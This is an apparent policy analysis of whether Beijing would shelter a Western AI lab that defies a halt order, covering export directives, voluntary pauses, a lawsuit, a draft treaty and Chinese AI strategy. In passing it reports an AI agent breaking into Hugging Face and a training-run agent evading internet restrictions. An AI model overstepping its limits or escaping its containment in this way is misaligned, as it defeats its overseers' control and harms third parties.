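# Would China or Another Rival Power Shelter a Western AI Lab That Defies a Halt Order?

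## What a halt order is and what a lab would have to move

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, running or releasing certain AI models. No Western government has yet ordered a lab to stop training, but a bill before the US Congress and a lawsuit in California could lead to such an order. Anyone who drafts one has to ask whether the lab might move abroad and carry on. To do that, the lab would need a host state, meaning one that lets it work on its territory. China is the obvious candidate, since it is the main American competitor in AI and is beyond the reach of American courts. Russia, the other rival great power, has a far smaller AI industry.

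Beijing might accept a lab that defied a halt order, because the lab would be too valuable to turn down. It might refuse the company, or take only its best people. Or it might never face the choice, because the lab could not leave its home country. No frontier lab has ever defected to a rival power, so the evidence for each possibility is indirect. It comes from laws, similar cases and what the parties seem to want.

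Much also depends on who else has stopped. In a one-sided halt, the lab's home government acts alone or with its allies while China continues its own AI work. If the United States and China have instead agreed to enforce a joint halt, China would break that agreement by sheltering the lab.

### What a lab consists of

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the easiest part of a lab to move. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. The source code that trains and runs the model is even smaller. Labs guard the weights closely, and guarding them is harder than transporting them.

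Staff can also travel by plane, but the lab cannot force them to go. Even if the board of directors voted to relocate, each researcher would decide separately, weighing family, citizenship, a mortgage and a possible criminal charge. Some would go, but many would not, and those who stayed would take part of the lab's value to other employers.

Much of what a lab's engineers know isn't written down. They know which training recipes failed last year, how to rescue a run when machines break halfway through, and which promising results on a small model vanish on a large one. A lab can move this knowledge only by moving the people who have it. Because the work is split among many teams, no one person knows all of it, and a dozen defectors would take only part of it with them.

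A lab could move very little of its compute, meaning its specialised chips and the power and data centres behind them. Much of the compute American labs use belongs to cloud companies that rent it out, and those companies would have strong reasons to obey the government and cut off a tenant that did not. A lab could wire its bank balance abroad if it acted early enough, but most of its money arrives over time through customers' payments and investors' commitments under Western contracts, and would stop coming soon after the lab broke the law.

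So the lab could plausibly bring a copy of its weights and code to Beijing, along with some of its staff. The host would have to supply the chips and funding. It would also have the weights from the first day, which would weaken the newcomers' bargaining position because they could then offer only their know-how and future work.

### The forms a halt could take, and the law as it stands

A government could order one company to stop and leave its competitors alone. That order is the easiest to write and probably the least likely to send a whole team abroad, because the staff could join a domestic competitor that is still working. A national halt would bind every lab above some threshold of size or capability, so researchers who wanted to keep building frontier models would have to look to another country. An international halt would bind several states, and the researchers' remaining options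 abroad would depend on which states had signed.

In December 2026 these forms are mostly theoretical. No US statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an AI model. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

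According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year.

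Even if it passed, the bill would leave a large gap, because it applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. A lab training an unreleased model for its own use would seem to fall outside it. In the incident that prompted the bill, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside an internal OpenAI test with a model the company had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the outgoing Congress ended.

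The powers are narrower or absent elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power applies to the European market and would not stop a training run in California. No treaty in force requires states to halt frontier training.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The nearest real case came from export controls, not from a law written for AI. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go abroad or to foreign nationals.

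In June 2026, Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, according to press accounts collected in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*. The fear was that users could reach the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened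 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting of the letter.

Legally, this was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use one to tell a single company confidentially that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. The letter also drew on the concept of a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil may count as exporting it to that person's home country.

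Anthropic obeyed the same day. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it went further than the letter required and switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround. It said the flaws found in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent process set down in statute.

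The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown observed that nobody had used those grounds before to require licences worldwide, regardless of country or purpose. The bureau had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and people who use Fable 5 remotely receive its answers without ever seeing its weights. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

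The weak point in the government's case is little comfort to a lab thinking of leaving, because the doubts concern access through a chat window. According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights themselves probably is a release of technology under the rules, and a lab moving to Beijing would be taking its weights with it.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began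 restoring access the next day. It added filters to Fable 5 that blocked more cybersecurity tasks but also, for a time, some routine coding work, and it promised the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. In July the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June letter and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

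The directive limited who could use two finished models but did not order Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic could still train their successors, sell its other products and, had it been able to check its users' nationality, keep offering the two models to Americans. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* likewise describes the general shutdown as the company's way of complying, not as something the government had ordered. The directive did affect research in one respect, because foreign employees lost the use of the company's best models for two weeks.

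The episode shows that an American administration can take a frontier model off the market in an afternoon, with one letter, on contested authority. It is much weaker evidence about whether a lab would defy a halt order. Anthropic faced a narrow order that it had good reason to think it could negotiate away, and it kept its offices, its chips and most of its revenue while it negotiated. Nearly any company would comply on those terms. An order to stop training for years would threaten a lab's existence, and nobody has seen how a lab responds to that.

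### Pauses by choice, and a request for one by court order

OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work in the following months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

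The other stop was broader. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has since put around its training and releases.

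OpenAI chose both pauses and could end them when it liked, so neither was a halt order. They show that a lab can stop a frontier run and restart it later. Stopping is therefore less damaging than a government might fear, but a lab that has stopped still has its weights, staff and plans, and so everything it would need to resume somewhere else.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, which would go far beyond what OpenAI had done voluntarily. Swenson (2026) first reported the suit for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law,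 alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They cite the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

An injunction on those terms would be the first true halt order against frontier labs. It would also be one-sided, since it would come from a state court, with no foreign policy behind it and no arrangement with Beijing. In early December the suit was three weeks old and the court had not ruled. The suit's chances are hard to judge because unfair competition law has never had to support a remedy like this one. President Trump, by contrast, had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, though Swenson found him open to more guardrails, and the Democrats who won Congress in November were promising regulation.

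### The "countries plan"

The nearest sign that a frontier lab might court a rival power is an episode at OpenAI in 2017, when the company was two years old and still a nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, a policy adviser named Page Hedley had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had a different proposal. OpenAI could make money from the rivalry between the great powers, China and Russia among them, and might even get them to bid against each other. People at the company came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its competitor Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts against the common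 good for fear of what the others will do. Every nation would have to fund OpenAI because holding back would come to seem dangerous.

One junior researcher recalled sitting in a meeting about the plan and thinking it was insane. According to The New Yorker, the executives liked the idea and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI disputes this, calling the description ridiculous and saying that people at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Farrow and Marantz say they reviewed documents from the time. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which supplies the date, is based on the same article, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

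Even if the story is accurate in every detail, it is evidence only that the leaders of a future frontier lab once thought of Beijing and Moscow as possible customers, not that they thought of moving there. A bidding war needs a seller who can deal with all sides, and a lab that fled to China would have only one buyer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI approached a Chinese or Russian official, and both the law and the money at stake have changed since. The employees' response may be more relevant here. The threat of resignations was enough to end a plan to take foreign governments' money, and emigrating would demand much more of the same kind of people.

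### What a host could do with a lab at the door

A host state would have four options, and it is easy to run them together under the word "defection".

The host could shelter the lab, letting it continue to operate under legal and physical protection. The team would stay together, keep working on its own models, and receive chips and money from the host or from companies close to it. This is the most expensive choice and the hardest to hide.

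A Chinese company or university could hire the lab's researchers one by one, as employers everywhere do, and the lab would cease to exist as an organisation. China would gain some of the know-how without having to answer for a fugitive company, and Washington would find it harder to say when anyone had done something hostile. Much of the disagreement about what Beijing would do comes from the difference between hiring individual researchers and sheltering the lab.

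A rival state could refuse to shelter the lab, either publicly or by never issuing visas. Even if it turned the staff away, its intelligence services might still try to obtain the model weights.

The host could also return the lab as part of a bargain. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, so handing over the lab's leaders would be a political decision, and the host could ask for something in exchange, perhaps looser American controls on chip sales. How much it could get would depend on how badly Washington wanted the lab back.

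A government could also move from one of these to another. It might offer shelter, learn what it could, and trade the founders home within a year, and they would have no court to appeal to. The host could send the people back, but returning the weights would be useless because it would keep a copy.

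## The case that Beijing would take the lab in

The case that Beijing would shelter a fleeing lab comes mainly from Western campaigners and treaty drafters who want to prevent it. None of them makes the whole argument in one place, but their writings together contain its four premises. First, advanced AI is a source of military and economic power, so a great power will make large sacrifices to get it. Second, China is behind the United States in building it. Third, a frontier lab that arrived with its weights and its best engineers would let China skip some of the work of catching up. Fourth, if Beijing refused the lab, another government might accept it. On this reasoning, Beijing has reason to take the lab in because a quarrel with Washington might pass, but the opportunity might not come again.

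Few people dispute that AI is worth having. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI, point out that armies have used it in wars from Ukraine to the latest conflict between the United States and Iran, and that it has brought large advances in biology. But Beijing does not put getting AI ahead of everything else. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. The H200 was better than the domestic chips the labs could get, but Beijing wanted the demand to go to Chinese chipmakers. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out sprint. It does suggest that Beijing will accept slower progress now to avoid depending on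 Americans later. A sheltered lab would raise that worry less than a chip order does, because the lab could not take back its weights the way Nvidia can stop shipping chips.

China lags behind the leading Western labs by months. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, counted 204 days between the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and that of the first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that he thought comparable for coding work. That model was Chinese. The lag gives Beijing a reason to want the lab, but such a short lag also limits what the lab is worth, because in a one-sided halt Chinese companies would be closing the gap while the lab was still setting up in China.

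The weakest of the four premises is that a rival host might take the lab first. Leahy and Alfour name the United Arab Emirates, along with China, as a place where American companies could build. But a lab needs a host with a great deal of compute, and most countries that have it depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Russia could offer protection but little compute. If Beijing felt any need to hurry, it would more likely be because a halt can end. The June directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a lab that can go back to work at home no longer needs a host.

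### Talent flight and the draft treaty

The fullest account of the danger comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, put large groups of AI chips under inspection and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

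Scher and colleagues worry about researchers moving because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. The number who could lead such work may be far smaller. David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI research lab, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to develop a frontier model. A note to *Article IX* of the treaty text on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites his estimate.

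In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that if even a few researchers moved to states outside the agreement, "ASI [artificial superintelligence] programs there gain disproportionate capability". It also warns that a member state could secretly send its forbidden research to unmonitored places abroad. Either possibility would make other governments slower to join, since they would give up their own programmes while expertise moved to countries that had given up nothing.

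Several articles of the draft address this. Under the "do-not-assist" obligations in Article VIII, section 4, member states, and the people and companies under their authority, could not fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. The obligations would still apply to people who move abroad, so a researcher who emigrated to escape the ban would still be breaking the law at home and would risk arrest.

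Article IX, section 2, covers how to find out who has left or is about to leave. Its mechanisms could include interviews with researchers who used to work in restricted fields, auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of former researchers' jobs and whereabouts. Under Article X, members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, share intelligence, and call inspections at 24 hours' notice when they had credible concerns. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a foreign government would have to offer them more.

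Other articles would affect the host. Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent states outside the treaty from developing superintelligence. It would also deny those states AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Articles XI and XII provide for protective actions against anyone who seems to be moving towards superintelligence, starting with sanctions and potentially escalating to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. Under Article XV, a member that left the treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and could still be a target afterwards.

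These articles apply less directly to China than they first appear to, because MIRI's plan has China as a founding member and the outside state that lures researchers away is another country. The warning applies to China only if China stays out. The halt would then be one-sided, and much of the plan would be less effective. Inspectors would have no right to enter Chinese data centres, and the chip controls would apply to a country that already has many chips and is trying to build its own supply chain. The interviews, the threat of prosecution and the paid alternative work would still be effective, because they act on people before they leave.

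In that situation, fleeing researchers might not even be MIRI's main problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and their estimate doesn't assume that any American engineers move to Beijing. Their draft is good evidence that people who have thought hard about a halt take relocation seriously, but poor evidence of how likely relocation is, because a treaty has to provide for bad cases even when they are improbable.

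### The fear of handing AI to China

ControlAI, like MIRI, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Some American campaigners want a narrower ban, on building new data centres in the United States. ControlAI's Leahy and Alfour object that companies could "simply move ASI development abroad", and they give China as one possible destination. As evidence they cite OpenAI's "countries plan", which they overstate as a proposal to auction the company to Russia and China, and employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta who have gone back to China to work for technology companies or help found start-ups.

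A company banned from building data centres in Virginia could lawfully build them in Abu Dhabi, subject to export controls, and keep its headquarters, customers and bank accounts. A lab that fled a halt order, by contrast, would be a fugitive. Leahy and Alfour argue convincingly that money and staff will look for the nearest legal alternative, but they give much less reason to expect a company to break the law by moving to an adversary's territory.

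The broader worry that restraint at home gives Beijing the lead is common among politicians and has been common among executives. President Trump has warned that China means to replace the United States as the dominant superpower by winning the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, is concerned about a covert Chinese campaign to turn Americans against AI so that China can win. Leahy and Alfour themselves call an American data-centre ban "unilateral disarmament". Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued together at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not.

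Graylin and Rosenwasser reject that argument, partly because China already reviews AI services before public release. They also note that Amodei changed his position in June 2026, when he endorsed binding pre-release tests and a government power to block unsafe models.

The argument that a halt would help China is about Chinese labs overtaking idle American ones, which could happen without anyone emigrating. It may even count against defection, since an executive who opposes a halt because it would help China could hardly protest by moving the company there. The leaders most likely to go would be those who wanted to finish the work and did not care which country had it, and there is little public evidence of how many such people run frontier labs.

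### China as the open partner

A lab that fled to Beijing would also be useful as propaganda. For much of 2026, Chinese officials and companies presented China as the open partner in AI and the United States as the country that shuts people out. American scientists who chose China because their own government had forbidden their work would make that message more convincing.

The June directive gave a small preview. The day after Anthropic switched off its two models, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" on X and stressed that GLM-5.2 was fully open. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that the rally in Zhipu's shares showed how quickly investors had seen the opportunity.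 The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 drew a similar contrast, describing one side as closing a door while the other opened one, in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026).

Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. They count the launch as one of three responses to the directive, along with an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese model whose makers advertised it as free of export-control risk. But GLM-5.2 came out in stages, which makes the timing harder to judge. Z.ai opened it to paying subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June. Lambert says the company published the weights only on 16 June, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. 新智元 also reported that some subscribers had begun testing the model about two days before the launch.

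So Z.ai had the model ready and could at most have chosen when to release it. Lambert thinks it did, since companies rarely release models on a Saturday, but he links the timing to a different grievance, Anthropic's silent safeguards against some uses of its models by AI researchers. Either way, a company was taking a free marketing opportunity, whereas the state would have to decide whether to shelter a fugitive lab, and doing so would be expensive.

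Chinese officials have used the same theme. In a Newsweek interview in late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Ambassador Xie Feng urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI. He warned against "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation", as ChinaTechNews reported, and said a Chinese open-weight model "came to the rescue" in the July breach at Hugging Face. That same week Ren Xianliang, secretary-general of the World Internet Conference, which holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, China, presented open-source development as a basis for a shared digital world. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Tech Isolationism With Global Open Source AI Push* (2026) describes this as a reply to Western containment.

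Other parts of Xie's interview support the opposite conclusion. He called AI a new frontier for cooperation between the two countries and said they should install "guardrails and brakes" together. He mentioned a first official dialogue on AI, a second round due in November and a new channel for reporting AI incidents. A government that wanted those talks to succeed would be reluctant to take in a company that Washington had ordered to stop, especially if the order was based on a danger that Beijing also claimed to take seriously.

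China also has no settled policy of openness. In July Tang wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should stay open to everyone and that security comes from broad participation. Popa (2026) notes in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models.

The propaganda motive is also hard to reconcile with the strategic one. To look generous, Beijing would have to let the world, including the Americans, use what the lab made, perhaps by publishing the weights. If it kept the models for itself, the project would look like any other secret state programme. It might welcome the lab publicly and still keep the models closed, but that would not give the foreign companies that Z.ai attracted in June what they wanted, which was a model they could run on their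 own machines.

### China's recruitment drive and the Carnegie study

Recruitment policy is better evidence of what Beijing wants than its speeches, because it costs money. China has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority, and over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In the same period, the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled staff.

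American labs rely heavily on foreign-born talent, who make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. After the June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had "strongly" argued to the government for hiring the best people from around the world. 赵 relays this from The Information, an American technology publication, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*.

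For a lab's Chinese-born staff, moving to Beijing would be more a return home than an exile, and they could now do serious work there. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told KrASIA that five or ten years ago the best research required a move to the United States, but that by 2025 China had many opportunities at the forefront. Some people have already gone back, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese technology company Tencent.

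The best available measure of how well the drive has worked is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They studied people with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors from their first degree to their current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. A researcher's "origin" in the study is the country of their first degree, which is usually but not always their country of birth.

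| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Elite researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

China's gain came mostly from keeping its own graduates, which Ma and Yang attribute to a booming domestic industry and tighter American visa rules. Chinese-origin researchers made up 57% of the 2025 sample, and 69% of them worked in China, which comes to about 39% of the whole sample. In total, 41% of the sample worked in China. Although China has made foreign recruitment a national priority, only about one in 25 of the elite researchers there had a first degree from another country. Because the published shares are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, and some of these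 people will be Chinese citizens who studied abroad.

The ratio of 30 to 1 compares two groups of researchers by where they work now. It does not count moves in any given year, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents it as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. The "1" also leaves out the people whom a Chinese recruiter has the best hope of winning, such as someone who took a first degree in Beijing, spent ten years at a Californian lab and then went home. The study counts that person among the Chinese-origin researchers who work in China, together with those who never left.

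The study is therefore evidence against the idea that foreign scientists are eager to move to China, but it is only partly relevant to a whole lab fleeing a halt order. It covers researchers who publish conference papers, and frontier labs keep much of their best work unpublished, so many of the engineers who matter most would not appear in it. Those who do appear mostly chose between countries while American labs were open and hiring, and a halt order would remove the option that most of them preferred. IANS also notes that many of these researchers probably decided where to study or work before the recent American visa restrictions and cuts in research funding.

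A researcher who takes a job in Beijing alone gives up colleagues and a project, while one who moves with the whole lab could keep both but might be prosecuted. The study does not cover that choice, or whether Beijing would grant the visas. The number of people involved might also be very small. If Luan is roughly right that fewer than 150 people could lead the development of a frontier model, a few dozen acceptances would matter a great deal to a host, and averages over ten thousand authors are a poor guide to what so few people would do.

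## The case that Beijing would refuse, or take only the people

Researchers willing to move would still need a government that wanted their lab. Sceptics doubt that Beijing would, because it wants AI that Chinese companies build, ordinary industries use and the Communist Party can control. A fleeing lab would bring a foreign team determined to keep building something its own government had banned as too dangerous. Beijing could turn that team away without giving up any of its own plans.

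### What Beijing wants from AI

VandeHei (2026) counted 52 mentions of AI in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, about five times as many as five years earlier (*Inside China's mind on AI*). The government wants AI in use across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, partly because the population is ageing and has shrunk four years in a row. VandeHei describes China as obsessed with adoption and state control, and the United States as obsessed with building superior AI faster.

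The Party's concern with control is about its own survival. When American technologists spent a week in September warning that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Its more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of "cognitive warfare" against China and of threats to its political system and ideology. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) also treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving Party control. A government with that fear would be wary of hosting a company that had just defied another government.

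Beijing also wants to depend less on foreigners. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, "independent and controllable" AI is a key objective at every level, from chips to finished models. The state gives the chip industry the most support and has given big technology companies the job of replacing foreign software frameworks.

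A lab can be "controllable" without being state-owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a system in which Beijing steers private labs through computing supplies, government purchases, technical standards and model registration. Beijing would consider harsher measures only in exceptional cases, such as a lab that became strategically indispensable while resisting state guidance. A Western lab that had fled to keep building what it liked could easily become such a case.

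Beijing's self-reliance policy is meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers who could one day withdraw, however, and it leaves plenty of room for learning from foreigners. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* found that Beijing planned to rely on itself while joining foreign research networks wherever that was useful. The Chinese government had funded 60 percent of the AI papers with European and Chinese co-authors that disclosed their funding. Beijing also welcomed foreign investors, who often bring managerial and technical know-how.

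### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

These objections would matter less if Beijing were racing to superintelligence, because it might then accept a troublesome lab to move faster. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, contrary to a common American assumption. OpenAI, for example, has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Prominent American commissions and think tanks have called for a Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks.

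Graylin and Rosenwasser agree, comparing AI to electricity and arguing that a country gains from spreading it widely and safely through industry, whichever lab crosses an ill-defined finish line first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and cars. It names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions who do talk about AGI. It also attributes part of the pattern to export controls and smaller budgets, which prevent Chinese companies from matching American spending on chips. If these companies are holding back only because they lack resources, their restraint is a poor guide to what they would do with more.

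Chinese scholars supply arguments for both sides. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports Jiang Yuhao's argument that heavy spending on AI has raised productivity among data-centre operators and software developers but hardly anywhere else. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool of production and warns that mythologising it could lead to strategic misjudgement. He hopes China can stop imitating the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, the two things a frontier lab would ask its host for. But he also admits that China lacks advanced training chips, has too few basic researchers and has mostly followed Western breakthroughs. A fleeing lab could help with the last two problems but not with the chips.

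Some Chinese writers are more worried about safety. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the conversation in English under the motto "Better slow than sorry". A November article in Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that had different goals from people and threatened human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

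An earlier piece on the Qiushi website comes closer to the case of a halted lab. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, blamed the July breach at Hugging Face on America's market-led approach and limited attention to safety, and urged the world's leading AI companies to be prudent. Having published that, the Party press would find it awkward to welcome a lab that Washington had stopped for being dangerous. Yet Zhong also rejected giving up AI development and objected to countries stretching national security to cover AI. Chinese officials could use that objection against the halt order.

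President Xi's stated position on AI could support either decision. He told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explains that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness. It also says that speed depends on China's own innovation and on the use of AI in industry, which is less encouraging for a foreign lab.

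The evidence that China is racing comes more from its labs than from its leaders. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian reports that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. Neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, although American labs expect to reach AGI this way. Qian concludes that Western analysts are looking for terms that Chinese researchers have no reason to use.

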